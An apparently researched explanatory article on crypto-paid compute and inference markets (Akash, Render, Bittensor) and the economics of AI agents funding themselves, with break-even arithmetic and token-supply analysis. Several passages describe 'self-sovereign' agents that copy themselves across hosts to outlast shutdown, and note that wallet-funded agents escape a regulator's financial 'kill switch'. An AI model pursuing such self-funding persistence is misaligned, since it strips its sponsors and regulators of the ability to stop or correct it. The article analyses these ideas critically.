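# Decentralized compute and inference markets paid in crypto tokens, and whether AI agents could fund themselves on them

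## What these markets sell and what self-funding means

Decentralized compute and inference markets are networks where many separate computer owners sell processing time, or the outputs of AI models, for crypto tokens. A crypto token is a tradable unit recorded on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together so that none can rewrite it alone. Akash, Render and Bittensor are among the best-known networks. *Where AI meets blockchain* (Wu, 2026) puts all crypto tokens tied to AI and decentralized computing at roughly 1 to 2% of the crypto market by value. The sector draws more interest than its size would suggest, partly because a buyer can pay for some of what the networks sell without opening a customer account, and a program can do this as well as a person. Some people therefore expect AI agents, meaning programs built around a language model that can browse the web, run code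 and use other services with little supervision, to earn money, buy their own computing and keep running without a human sponsor.

Projects were pooling strangers' computers before crypto tokens existed. SETI@home, which began in 1999, used volunteers' idle processor time to search for radio signals from extraterrestrials. Newer networks pay their suppliers and are called "decentralized physical infrastructure networks", or DePINs. *Are you a DePIN?* (Andrew and Ballandies, 2025) tries to define this loose term. It requires that the suppliers, the people who maintain the service and the buyers be distinct groups, that the network reward suppliers in crypto tokens, and that suppliers earn the reward by contributing physical equipment. Akash meets this definition, but Bitcoin doesn't, because the miners who supply its computing power also run the service.

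Any new marketplace needs suppliers to attract buyers and buyers to attract suppliers. Crypto tokens help because a token that might rise in price gives people a reason to install machines before customers arrive. As a result, a network can have a lot of equipment and very little trade. Despite the name, the definition doesn't cover who governs the network. Andrew and Ballandies acknowledge this and note that earlier research had found centralized governance in some of these networks.

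### Machine time, finished jobs and model outputs

Akash and io.net sell machine time. The buyer rents a computer for a period and runs whatever software they like on it. Most AI customers want a machine with a GPU (graphics processing unit), a chip that carries out many calculations at once. Engineers developed GPUs for drawing images, and the chips turned out to suit AI models very well. Akash came from Overclock Labs, which Greg Osuri and Adam Bozanich co-founded, according to Horn in *Akash Weekly*. Akash Network scheduled the launch of its first main network for 25 September 2020.

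Machine time is the most general of the products for an agent, since the agent's own code has to run somewhere. The agent may also need a machine to run its model. Running a trained model to get an output is called inference. Anyone with a suitable GPU can do this with an open-weight model, whose parameters (the numbers set by training) are available for download. Closed models run only on machines that their developers or the developers' partners control, so an agent that depends on one also depends on those companies' willingness to serve it.

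Render mainly sells a specialised service, rendering, which turns a description of a three-dimensional scene into finished images. Film and design studios need a lot of it. According to Render Network, Jules Urbach, the founder of the graphics software company OTOY, conceived the network in 2009. It held its first public sale of crypto tokens in October 2017 and opened to the public on 27 April 2020. Wu lists Render's crypto token as paying for "GPU time", which is correct but easy to misread, because a customer with a scene to render receives images rather than the use of a machine on which an agent could run.

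On Bittensor, a buyer can send a prompt to a model and receive an answer without renting the machine that runs it. Jacob Steeves and Ala Shaabana founded the network, which went live in 2021. It consists of separate markets called subnets, each with its own task, and some of them sell this service, called inference. An agent could use one of these subnets for its model and run its own code, which needs far less computing power, on a cheap machine elsewhere.

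The word "token" has two meanings here, and they are easiest to confuse when discussing inference. Sellers meter and price the use of language models in text tokens, units of text each roughly the length of a short word. Text tokens measure how much text a model has read or written. They are unrelated to crypto tokens, and nobody can trade them or keep them in a wallet. A buyer of inference on one of these networks may well pay for a million text tokens with a fraction of a crypto token, and much writing on the subject uses "token" for both.

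### Why a program struggles to open an account

Most people who need a server rent one from a cloud company such as Amazon Web Services (AWS). Under the AWS customer agreement, last updated on 1 June 2026, customers declare that they can lawfully enter into contracts. They must have an account with a valid email address and payment method, and they are responsible for whatever happens under that account. AWS's published sign-up steps also include a billing address, a verification code sent by telephone and sometimes a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep programs out.

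A capable agent might clear some of these hurdles, because getting an email address or reading a code from a phone line is a technical task, and agents improve at technical tasks. But skill does not give an agent the legal standing to make a contract. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform in England and Wales, traces many of the legal issues that AI raises partly to the fact that AI "does not have legal personality", as New Law Journal's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) reported. Legal personality allows a human being or a company to own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name, according to the Commission's list quoted in Artificial Lawyer's *Should AI Be Granted 'Legal Personality'?* (2025). The Commission floated the idea of granting some form of it to AI systems but made no specific proposal. Until a legislature grants AI legal personality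 in some form, an agent that clicks "I accept" either acts for a person or company, who is then the real customer, or makes a false declaration.

The payment method raises the same difficulty, since a bank card needs a bank account. In the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Customer identification program requirements for banks* requires a bank to obtain a name, an address, an identification number and, for an individual, a date of birth before it opens an account. Americans must give a taxpayer number, while foreigners may give a passport number instead. A company can be the customer if it can produce papers such as certified articles of incorporation, so an agent could in practice operate a company's account. But a person has to form the company, and that person can take the account away from the agent.

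### What a wallet changes

A crypto wallet is a pair of cryptographic keys. The public key yields an address to which anyone can send funds, and the private key signs the instructions to move them. A program can generate the pair by itself, without any institution's approval, and whoever holds the private key can spend the money. Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the crypto exchange Coinbase, argued in a post of 9 March 2026 that agents will transact in crypto because they cannot pass a bank's identity checks and a wallet requires none (FinTech Weekly, 2026). Coinbase had released wallet infrastructure for agents the month before, so he had a commercial interest in the argument. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes much the same argument without a product to sell, and adds that nobody can disable a wallet at the level of the blockchain protocol.

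Most agents that transact this way do not hold the networks' own crypto tokens for long, if at all. Wu reports that they deal mainly in stablecoins, crypto tokens meant to keep a fixed value, usually one US dollar, because an agent with bills to pay needs predictable prices. The most common choice is USDC. Using it brings back a little of the dependence that the wallet was supposed to remove, since Circle, which issues USDC, can freeze the coins at a given address even though it cannot control the wallet. Blockchain payments are also final, so an agent that sends money to the wrong place, or is tricked into sending it, cannot ask a bank to reverse the payment.

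How much the wallet matters depends on whether the agent has an owner. In *bots and bank accounts*, dgwbirch (2024) answered an earlier version of Armstrong's claim by pointing out that an AI may be unable to open a bank account, but nothing stops it from using one. Using one has since become easier. Some of the largest American banks, including JPMorgan, restrict agents' access to consumers' accounts, but Yang's *How Smaller Banks Are Giving Agents Access to Accounts* describes smaller banks that allow it. In September 2026, the payments company Ant International introduced a business account that an agent can hold, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (2026). Ant monitors the agent's activity, the business can intervene, and Ant covers the loss if a malicious prompt deceives the agent.

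Cloud companies have also been making their services easier for agents to use. Cloudflare (2026), which hosts websites and applications, announced on 30 April that agents could create accounts, buy web addresses and deploy software on behalf of their users. The payments company Stripe vouches for the user's identity and by default caps the agent's spending at $100 a month with any one provider, and a human must accept Cloudflare's terms. Less than two months later, in *Temporary Cloudflare Accounts for AI agents*, Chatterjee, Martinho and Irvine-Broque called the ordinary sign-up process "a wall built for humans" and announced temporary accounts that let agents put software online without signing up. Cloudflare deletes each temporary account after 60 minutes unless someone signs in and claims it.

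In each of these arrangements, a person or business backs any account that lasts, so a wallet removes a narrower obstacle than Armstrong's argument suggests. An agent with a willing sponsor can already pay for many things by conventional means. The wallet matters most to an agent that has no sponsor, or whose sponsor wants to be able to withdraw. Regulators might care for the same reason. *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, proposed that if agents come to rely on systems such as Visa, SWIFT and Stripe, withdrawing access could act as a "kill switch". This would not stop an agent that earned and spent entirely from its own wallet, and the post also considered mandatory registration of wallets that agents control.

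### Holding, spending, earning and breaking even

Reports about agents and money often conflate four things. The first is holding a wallet, which means the agent's software has access to a private key. This takes almost no capability and proves very little. The developer may keep a copy of the key and has usually supplied any money in the wallet.

An agent that spends from its wallet goes further, since it decides at least some payments without a person approving each one. Wu notes that most such deployments still have spending limits and a list of permitted actions. But even an agent that spends freely may depend entirely on other people for its money.

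Earnings are harder to fake, but they are easy to overrate. Qu and colleagues cite a report of an agent that wrote and published more than 2,000 blog posts and took in about $200 within a week. Whether the agent could support itself on that revenue depends on how much it spent on inference and hosting, and whether it would have earned as much in a second week.

An agent is self-funding only when its own earnings cover its running costs over a stated period. Earnings don't include the developer's initial funding, donations, or a rise in the price of a crypto token that somebody gave the agent. The period matters because one good trade can pay for a month of computing and the next can lose the whole balance.

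A self-funding agent is not necessarily independent. Qu and colleagues reserve the term "self-sovereign agent" for a system that funds itself and can also move or copy itself between hosts and adapt when conditions change. In their scheme, an agent that only covers its own expenses is still tied to a particular machine or account, and anyone who shuts that down stops the agent, however much money it has.

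### What the evidence has to settle

A crypto wallet alone may not be enough for an agent to buy what it needs. A seller that accepts tokens may still want an email address or a signature on its terms. Besides a GPU, the agent needs storage, probably a web address, and access to the places where it would sell its work, many of which have their own sign-up pages.

An agent that rents a computer has to trust its owner, a stranger who may be able to read the machine's memory. The agent's private key has to be in that memory when the agent makes a payment. An agent that buys answers instead runs the risk that they didn't come from the model it paid for.

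If a company, a foundation or a handful of large token holders can change the network's rules or exclude a class of customer, they could shut the agent down, just as a conventional provider could.

These markets may not have enough real supply at a price that lasts. Wu found 327,000 registered devices on io.net, but only roughly 2,000 to 7,000 were active on a typical day. Old registrations and fake ones from 2024 inflated the registered count. Wu also judges that the networks still depend on a subsidy, paid to suppliers in new crypto tokens. Prices can rise when that subsidy shrinks.

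An agent that can buy computing on an open market could still run out of money if it doesn't earn enough to cover the price. Qu and colleagues think self-sovereign agents are a near-term possibility, but they concede that there is "still limited evidence" that agents can be economically autonomous for extended periods in realistic environments.

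## The budget a self-funding agent has to balance

Qu and colleagues treat self-funding as one stage on the way to self-sovereignty. They define a self-sovereign agent as one that pays for itself, moves between hosts and adapts, and that also plans, decides and acts online without continuing human involvement.

One classification divides agents into four levels. At level 1, an agent can use tools, but a sponsor supplies its accounts, machines and money. A level 2 agent controls its own funds and earns enough to cover its costs. At level 3, it can also start copies of itself on new machines and pass on its keys and memory, and it persists if copies appear faster than anyone shuts them down. A level 4 agent also revises its own strategies and code, testing each change before relying on it.

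An agent reaches level 2 when its expected revenue over some period, such as a day or a week, at least equals its operating costs over the same period:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

Here E[R] is expected revenue. The costs are, in order, inference, outside tools and model services, rented machines and storage, blockchain transaction fees, and money wasted on failed attempts. Qu and colleagues don't estimate the terms individually, but they mention that the AI company MiniMax reports running costs of about a dollar an hour for one of its models in some configurations, or about $24 a day for an agent that runs continuously. They also warn that the software that lets a model act over many steps can use a great many text tokens, so an agent may be expensive to run even if its model is cheap.

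### Breaking even one job at a time

The agent's success rate affects both what it earns and what it wastes, and this is easier to see in a budget for individual jobs. Suppose the agent pays a fixed cost F each day for its machine and storage, whether or not it finds work. Each attempt at a job costs c, mostly for inference. The attempt succeeds with probability p, and the customer pays v for a success and nothing for a failure. If the agent makes n attempts a day, it earns npv on average and spends nc on top of its fixed cost. It breaks even when

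n(pv − c) ≥ F

Retries need no separate term, because every failed attempt already counts towards n.

The following numbers are purely illustrative. Fixed costs are $5 a day, an attempt costs $0.50 and a successful job pays $20.

| Success rate | Average income per attempt | Margin per attempt | Attempts needed per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $10.00 | $9.50 | about one every two days |
| 10% | $2.00 | $1.50 | 4 |
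| 5% | $1.00 | $0.50 | 10 |
| 3% | $0.60 | $0.10 | 50 |
| 2.5% | $0.50 | zero | no number is enough |

The margin is zero when the success rate is c/v, here 2.5%. Below that, the agent loses more money the more it works. Qu and colleagues cite the same success rate from a 2025 test on freelance projects, though newer models are much stronger. Just above the threshold, the required workload rises steeply, so a drop in the success rate from 5% to 3% multiplies it by five. In a March 2026 version of their paper, Qu and colleagues give the example of an agent that earns $5 for work such as designing a poster and pays $0.75 in running costs. If each attempt cost $0.75, customers would have to accept at least 15% of its posters to cover that cost.

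Equivalently, the average cost of one success, c/p, must be less than v. In the example, this cost is $10 at a 5% success rate and $20 at 2.5%. *Efficient Agents* (2025) calls it "cost-of-pass" and uses it to compare AI agents. The measure comes from *Cost-of-Pass* (2025), by Erol and colleagues, which compares models with the cost of getting a correct answer from a human expert. The expert's price is roughly the most an agent can charge its customers, and it may have to charge much less if other agents offer the same service.

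Inference can already be very cheap next to a $20 payment. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) estimates costs for eighteen models on 507 simulated business tasks, with 20 trials of each task. Counting failed attempts, GPT-5.4 cost about $0.13 per success and Claude Opus 5 about $0.48. Total spending divided by the number of tasks the model completed in all 20 trials was $6.80 for GPT-5.4 and $13.30 for Claude Opus 5. That spending includes all 20 runs of every task, so these figures are not the price of one dependable job. Together with the costs per success, they imply that about 39% of GPT-5.4's successes came on tasks it never failed, against 71% for Claude Opus 5. An agent whose customers leave after one bad job might do better with the more expensive model.

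Transaction fees also matter when payments are small. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026), which proposes blockchain infrastructure for agents, contrasts card processors' minimum fee of about $0.30 with fees of a fraction of a cent on some blockchain systems. If a seller added the $0.30 card fee to each attempt, c in the example would rise to $0.80 and the break-even success rate to 4%. An agent could avoid most of these card fees by buying credit in bulk, so the blockchain's advantage is largest for an agent that buys tiny amounts from many sellers.

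A weakness of this budget is that it treats n as the agent's choice. At a 5% success rate, the agent disappoints 19 customers for each one it satisfies, and few marketplaces would tolerate that for long. The arithmetic works best where failures are invisible or harmless, for instance if the agent can test its own output and discard bad attempts before anyone sees them.

### Savings for a bad week

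A budget that balances on average can still fail. At ten attempts a day and a 5% success rate, the agent in the example spends $10 a day and gets paid about once every two days. It has nearly a 3% chance of earning nothing in a given week, while still owing $70 for that week. Over a year, it has about a 75% chance of at least one such week. If its average surplus is exactly zero, it will eventually exhaust any finite savings, a standard result about random walks. Qu and colleagues recognise that an agent needs reserves "to absorb variance and failures", but their break-even condition does not include them.

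This agent would spend $300 a month. If it saves in a crypto token that might lose a fraction d of its value before the money is needed, it has to hold $300/(1 − d) to cover one month, or $600 for a 50% fall. The price of computing can also change. *TokenBank* (2026), which proposes financial contracts for AI services, notes that an agent may know how much inference it will need next month without knowing what it will cost. To cover a 20% price rise as well as the 50% fall, the agent needs $720. On a network that subsidises its prices with its own crypto token, both could happen together, because a fall in the token also shrinks the subsidy.

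The agent can avoid most of the exchange-rate risk by saving in a stablecoin and converting only when a bill comes due. But at ten attempts a day it has no surplus on average, so to fund the reserve it must find more work or start with a sponsor's money. If the developer also takes a share of any surplus, as in one arrangement that Qu and colleagues describe, the break-even point doesn't change, but the reserve grows more slowly.

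Xu suggests that agents could borrow instead, using their record of completed work as collateral. Borrowing might let an agent survive with smaller savings. An agent that defaulted would lose its reputation, but that would not repay the lender, and the agent could create a new wallet for free. Xu also proposes that agents bid for machine time from their wallets. Bidding could reduce F when machines are idle, though it would make F harder to predict.

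### The case for narrow or intermittent profit

Qu and colleagues accept that costs may exceed revenue for now. They think this helps explain why no fully self-sovereign agent exists, but not that it rules one out. An agent can cover its costs by doing one kind of job well, or by earning only in some periods. They expect more kinds of work to become profitable as models become more efficient and infrastructure gets cheaper.

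On 16 March 2026, Qu and colleagues wrote that benchmark results showed agents earning enough to cover their costs on a range of tasks. By 13 April they had replaced that claim with the statement that agents struggle to generate value consistently in work that requires extended interaction and coordination. The April version was also the first to include the argument about narrow or intermittent profit, which is more cautious than the March claim and needs less evidence.

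The narrow half of the argument is sound as far as it goes, because an agent's budget depends on the jobs it accepts, not on the average job. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that on software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying a task that the agent always fails wastes money. Suppose the 5% success rate in the earlier example means that the agent can always do one job in 20 and can never do the other 19. If it could recognise the right job at no cost, each success would take $0.50 of inference instead of $10. An agent's budget therefore depends heavily on whether it can cheaply judge which jobs it can do.

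An agent that profits only intermittently has more trouble covering its costs, because the fixed cost continues when it has no work. Suppose the agent finds work on only ten days in every thirty. It still owes $150 for the month, so at a 5% success rate it must make 30 attempts on each working day instead of ten. If it could shut down almost completely on idle days and pay $0.50 for each, it would owe $60 for the month and need only 12 attempts per working day.

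In *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, a work of speculative design, Hu and Fangting (2026) point out that an agent on a blockchain freezes rather than dies when its money runs out, and anyone who tops up its wallet can revive it, even decades later. That works for code and balances stored on the blockchain, but an agent on a rented machine also needs somebody to preserve its files and private key after it stops paying rent. An agent that depends on donations from strangers also isn't self-funding.

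### Why longer jobs cost more

The argument against Qu and colleagues' optimism is that costs rise faster than the length of a job. A longer job has more steps, and an early mistake can ruin all the work that depends on it. METR measures how well a model handles long tasks by its "time horizon", which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In the simplest account, which the philosopher Toby Ord once favoured, an agent has the same risk of failing in every minute of a task. An agent that completes half of one-hour jobs would then complete a quarter of two-hour jobs and a sixteenth of four-hour jobs.

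On that account, the four-hour job takes 16 attempts on average instead of two, and each attempt uses about four times as much inference, so a success costs the agent about 32 times as much as on the one-hour job. A person who charges by the hour would charge only four times as much.

Cheaper inference helps surprisingly little. Let T be the time horizon, w the hourly rate a human would charge, and k the agent's inference cost for each hour of equivalent human work. A job of t hours pays wt if it succeeds and costs kt to attempt, so the agent profits only if its success rate exceeds k/w. With constant risk the success rate is 2^(−t/T), and the longest job on which the agent breaks even is

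T × log₂(w/k)

Halving the price of inference lengthens that limit by just one time horizon. Doubling the time horizon doubles it.

Success rates on long tasks probably fall less steeply than a constant risk of failure would imply. Hamilton (2026) reanalysed METR's data with a curve that lets the risk of failure change during a task, so that the success rate becomes 2^(−(t/T)^κ). When κ is 1 the risk is constant, and when it is lower the risk falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found values of roughly 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for humans, who seldom fail once they are past the start of a task. Ord has accepted that the risk probably declines. Even with a declining risk, a job's cost grows faster than its length.

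Someone also has to check the work. *Assessment of RAG and Fine-Tuning for Industrial Question-Answering-Applications* (2026) adds the cost of checking to the cost-of-pass calculation, along with the chance that the user gives up and asks a person to do the job. It assumes $0.10 for a person to check an answer and $1 to produce one. In the earlier example, a $0.10 check on every attempt would raise the break-even success rate from 2.5% to 3%, and a $1 check would raise it to 7.5%. If the customer does the checking, they will want a lower price.

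For long jobs, checking the work can cost more than the inference. The next table again uses illustrative figures. Inference costs a tenth of the human hourly rate, and a reviewer paid that same rate spends a fifth of the job's length checking each attempt. Each entry is the longest job on which the agent breaks even, ignoring fixed costs, as a multiple of the agent's time horizon.

| | Constant risk | Falling risk (κ = 0.7) |
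|---|---|---|
| No human review | 3.3 | 5.6 |
| No human review, inference at half price | 4.3 | 8.1 |
| Human review | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Human review, inference at half price | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| Human review, free inference | 2.3 | 3.3 |

With a human reviewer, even free inference does not take the agent past 3.3 time horizons.

Automatic checks change the result far more. If a job is four time horizons long and the risk of failure is constant, an agent that attempts it whole needs 16 attempts on average, or 64 horizons' worth of work, for each success. If the agent can divide the job into four equal pieces and test each one with a program, it repeats only the pieces that fail and needs eight horizons' worth on average. Not every job can be divided this way, and METR deliberately builds its tasks as coherent units that can't be trivially split up.

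### Which assumptions decide the matter

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Qu and colleagues' argument requires only one profitable kind of job, and the cost argument mainly limits how long that job can be. An agent could satisfy both by doing short jobs that a program can check. The size of that niche depends on a few assumptions, some of which have changed a great deal within a year.

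Time horizons have grown quickly. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, recalled that in January the longest measured horizon on METR's software tasks was about five hours. By March the estimate for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, was about 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR released its latest measurements on 20 November, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. With human review and the figures in the table, raising the horizon from five hours to 40 raises the limit from around nine to 11 hours of work to nearly 70 to 90, which leaves room for substantial projects.

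AI models are improving fastest on work that is easiest to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that METR's November tests included open-ended work, in which AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who judged none of them useful. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for its employees. METR also warns that its main tasks are cleaner than most paid work and that scores drop substantially when people judge the whole result. Customers who buy work that requires judgment still have good reason to pay for a reviewer.

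Short jobs may be riskier than they look. If the risk of failure falls during a task, more failures come early, and Ord points out that success rates on tasks shorter than the time horizon are then lower than his first model implied. For a job a tenth as long as the horizon, constant risk gives a failure rate of about 7%, while falling risk with κ = 0.7 gives about 13%. The difference hardly affects the cost of inference, but it could decide whether a regular customer stays. Hamilton's curve and METR's own fit the data about equally well, but they differ most for very easy and very hard tasks, where measurements are scarce, so nobody yet knows how often a good agent fails at simple work.

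The agent also has to run the business, which means finding customers, handling complaints and noticing when there is no more demand for a line of work. This is a long job with no automatic test of success. A sponsor could set all this up before launch and the agent would still meet Qu and colleagues' definition, which allows human help at the start but excludes continuing human participation. An agent that needs a person to rescue it every few months would not meet the definition, even if its accounts balanced.

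The price is the most questionable assumption. In both arguments, the agent tends to charge close to what a human would. But for short, standardised, easily checked work, the customer could run the same model directly, and so could any number of rival agents. Qu and colleagues expect self-sovereign agents to push down wages for standardised digital tasks, which would also lower the agents' own revenue. In the first example, if competition cut the payment from $20 to $10, an agent with a 5% success rate would have no margin left.

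## How Akash and Render sell machine time

One fixed cost for an agent is the machine that runs its code. Akash rents out machines by auction, where the buyer sets a maximum price and providers compete to offer less. Render built its business by selling finished jobs and later moved into general AI work.

### One purchase on Akash

The buyer starts with a short file that lists the software to run, the processors, memory and storage it needs, and the most the buyer will pay. The software comes as a container image, a package that holds a program and everything it needs to run. The buyer then posts the request to the Akash blockchain with a deposit. Akash Network's *Deployments & Lifecycle* lists a minimum deposit of about 5 ACT, a credit worth one dollar per unit, plus a small transaction fee in AKT, the network's main crypto token. The deposit goes into escrow, an account from which the blockchain's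 software pays the provider bit by bit.

Providers have about five minutes to bid at or below the buyer's maximum price, and bids usually arrive within two. The buyer can accept the lowest bid or pay more for a provider with a better reputation or location. Accepting a bid creates a lease, which fixes the price and reserves the machine.

The program cannot start until the buyer sends the provider a manifest, a more detailed description of the workload, directly over the internet. Under the default setting in Akash Network's *Manifest Service*, the provider closes the lease if no manifest arrives within five minutes. Otherwise it downloads the image and starts the program, typically within a minute.

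From then on, the escrow pays the provider each time a new block is added to the blockchain, about every six seconds. The program stops as soon as the balance reaches zero, and Akash sends no warning. A buyer who closes the lease early gets the unspent money back.

| Step | Where it happens |
|---|---|
| Request, maximum price and deposit | Blockchain |
| Bids | Blockchain |
| Lease and agreed price | Blockchain |
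| Manifest | Directly between buyer and provider |
| Running the program, logs, internet access | Provider's servers |
| Payment | Blockchain |

The blockchain can enforce the price and the payment, but it can't make a provider's server work. Payments continue automatically until somebody closes the lease. If an agent's only machine fails, the agent can't close its own lease, so the escrow might keep paying for a dead server until the money runs out.

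Prices per block are also easy to misread, because bids are in millionths of an ACT. The winning bid in Akash Network's own example is 8,500 millionths per block, or $5.10 an hour. At that price, a deposit of 5 ACT would last just under an hour. The example gives more than eight hours because of a tenfold error in its calculation, so an agent that used it to budget would lose its server hours earlier than it expected.

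A program can carry out the whole purchase once it has the credit. Akash Network's command-line tool has an option that accepts the cheapest bid without confirmation. *Q1 2026 Report* (Javed, 2026) describes AkashGuard, an agent that the third-placed team built at a hackathon Akash co-hosted in February 2026. AkashGuard checks running services every 30 seconds. If a service has failed and the agent is more than 70% confident in its diagnosis, it closes the service's lease, accepts a bid for a replacement and waits until the new service is up.

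### How the payment burns and creates AKT

Akash at first took payment only in AKT, whose price moved too much for buyers and providers to plan around. It later also accepted stablecoins such as USDC and passed part of the fees to people who stake AKT, which means locking it up to help secure the blockchain. Usage grew, but buyers no longer needed AKT. The "burn and mint" system, which went live on 23 March 2026, is meant to give buyers a dollar price while still routing every purchase through AKT.

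The buyer supplies AKT, or pays by card and Akash's website buys the AKT. The network takes, or "burns", the AKT and creates ACT worth the same number of dollars. ACT is tied to one account, whose owner can only spend it on Akash or convert it back to AKT at the current price.

Under Akash Network's specification, *Burn Mint Equilibrium On Akash*, the network pays providers in AKT when a bill falls due. According to the later *BME Testnet Overview* and the current user guide, providers instead receive ACT, a dollar credit they can hold for a while and burn for AKT when they choose.

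Suppose a buyer needs $100 of computing when AKT costs $0.50. Ignoring fees, the purchase burns 200 AKT. What the provider gets depends on the price of AKT at conversion:

| Price at conversion | AKT the provider receives | Change in circulating AKT |
|---|---|---|
| $0.625 | 160 | −40 |
| $0.50 | 200 | 0 |
| $0.40 | 250 | +50 |

In general, a purchase of D dollars changes the circulating supply by

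D/P₂ − D/P₁

where P₁ is the price when the buyer burns AKT and P₂ is the price when the provider converts. The supply shrinks if AKT has risen in between and grows if it has fallen.

### Does every purchase shrink the supply?

Javed (2026) wrote in *What Burn-Mint Equilibrium Means for Akash* that the system turns every workload "into a deflationary event", and repeated the claim in the quarterly report. Under the formula, this is true only when the price of AKT doesn't fall. The specification includes cases in which a purchase increases the supply.

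Falls in AKT's price are not rare. *Akash Network Is Moving Its AI Cloud From Its Own Blockchain* (Daodu, 2026) reports that AKT cost $0.61 on 3 November 2026, after falling 12.1% in a week. A buyer who spent $100 at the start of that week would have burned about 144 AKT, while a provider who converted the same $100 at the end would have received about 164 AKT.

Fees barely change this. The specification sets an initial spread of 0.25%, so $100 of credit would take about 200.5 AKT in the example instead of 200. If the price stayed the same, half an AKT would remain out of circulation. A price fall of slightly more than 0.25% would cancel the effect.

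Javed also says the AKT left over after a price rise is permanently removed from the supply, but "burned" AKT goes into a vault, and the network records how much it may pay out again. When providers convert, the network pays them from the vault first and creates new AKT only if the vault runs short. AKT left over from one purchase can so return to circulation when a later provider converts after the price falls.

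The main safeguard compares the value of the AKT in the vault with the value of the ACT that people hold. When the ratio drops below 0.95, the network issues a warning and takes longer to create new ACT. Akash Network's *Circuit Breaker Halt State Testing* specifies that below 0.90 the network creates no new ACT but still converts ACT to AKT. If the vault held only the 200 AKT from the example, the ratio would be 1 at $0.50 and 0.90 at $0.45. At $0.40, the network would already have stopped creating ACT, but the provider would still get 250 AKT. The safeguard limits new debt during a crash, but the network still has to pay its existing debt with more AKT.

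The real vault seems to have had a much bigger cushion. The anonymous review site ownyourmind.pages.dev puts its ratio at about 2.4, so AKT would have had to fall by more than 60% to trigger a halt. The same site estimates that the system removes a net 5,500 AKT or so a day. But the network also creates AKT to reward stakers and fund development, and the site calculates that supply still grows by about 7.1% a year after the burns, compared with 8% without them. The site is a weak source for exact figures, but whether AKT is deflationary depends on all the new AKT, and Javed counts only the AKT that passes through purchases.

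Buyers' unspent credit keeps some AKT off the market. If customers typically hold a week's worth of credit, the vault contains about a week's spending, and that amount grows only when customers spend more or prepay for longer. A $100 purchase also adds less to demand for AKT than it might appear, because a provider with an electricity bill will soon sell $100 worth of AKT.

For an agent, the dollar price matters more than the supply of AKT. An agent can save for next month's server in ACT without betting on AKT's price, although it can't spend ACT outside Akash. During a halt, running workloads should continue and buyers can top up their escrow directly with AKT, according to Akash Network's *Circuit Breaker & Mint Status*. But Akash Network's *Core Concepts* says that new workloads require ACT, so an agent that lost its server during a halt and had no spare ACT might be unable to rent another.

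### Render's jobs and its version of burn and mint

Render divides the frames of a customer's animation among many operators' GPUs and measures the work in OctaneBench hours. OctaneBench is a speed test based on Octane, OTOY's rendering software. A GPU that scores 500 on the test does 500 OctaneBench hours of work in an hour. A job of 5,000 OctaneBench hours would take that GPU ten hours, or ten such GPUs one hour, and the customer would pay the same either way.

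Render sorts its machines into tiers, partly by their operators' record on earlier jobs, and the price per unit depends on the tier. The Priority tier offers faster or more reliable service than the Economy tier, which is cheaper but may make jobs wait. The original scheme also had a more expensive tier for vetted partners, which suited studios that needed to protect unreleased films.

Render adopted burn and mint before Akash did, and its version works differently. Jobs are priced in ordinary money, and each payment burns the equivalent amount of RENDER, the network's crypto token. The total amount of new RENDER follows a schedule that the network's governance process sets in advance. Operators receive part of it, divided according to the work they did and the time their machines were available.

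The token's price has nearly opposite effects on the two networks. If Render issues 100,000 RENDER over some period and customers spend $100,000, then at $0.50 per token they burn 200,000 RENDER and the supply falls. At $2, they burn only 50,000 and the supply grows. On Akash, a high price doesn't itself change the supply, but a rising price shrinks it. Render operators can also earn more or less than customers pay, whereas an Akash provider always earns what the buyer agreed to pay for the lease.

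Render now also offers its GPUs for general AI work under the brand Dispersed. Much of this work resembles rendering. A company with a million images to label or a large batch of prompts to answer can split the job among whichever machines are free. If one machine drops out, another repeats its share.

### A batch job and a server that never stops

It is harder to find a machine for an agent's own program than for a batch job. The program has to be running whenever a customer sends a message, and it needs its files and private key on whatever machine runs it. Akash can host such a program, but the costs and risks differ from those of a batch job.

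Akash Network's *GPU Rental Pricing* lists an average price of $0.36 an hour for an RTX 4090, a consumer GPU with 24 gigabytes of memory. A three-hour batch job on one costs $1.08, so the buyer loses very little if the provider disappears halfway through. Renting the same GPU for 30 days costs about $259. An H100, a data-centre GPU that can run much larger models, costs $2.73 an hour, or nearly $2,000 for 30 days.

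An agent that buys its inference elsewhere doesn't need a GPU. *Core Concepts* prices a small web service at roughly $5 to $10 a month. In the earlier example, with a 5% success rate and $0.50 of bought inference per attempt, a fixed cost of $5 a day required ten attempts a day. A $10-a-month server would require less than one, and an RTX 4090 about 17. The RTX 4090 would require only nine if a model running on it replaced all the bought inference and succeeded just as often. It probably wouldn't succeed as often, because the best open-weight models don't fit in the card's 24 gigabytes of memory. Renting a GPU makes sense for an agent with enough work to keep it busy, but a cheap server is a better start for most others.

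The always-on server also ties up more money. Akash Network recommends putting 30 to 90 days of payments into escrow for a service meant to run indefinitely, or $259 to $778 for the RTX 4090. For a batch job, the buyer only has to cover the expected running time plus a margin. Javed's *Q4 2025 Report* describes an October 2025 upgrade that lets several people pay into a workload's escrow without owning the workload. A sponsor could therefore keep an agent's server running without holding the agent's keys.

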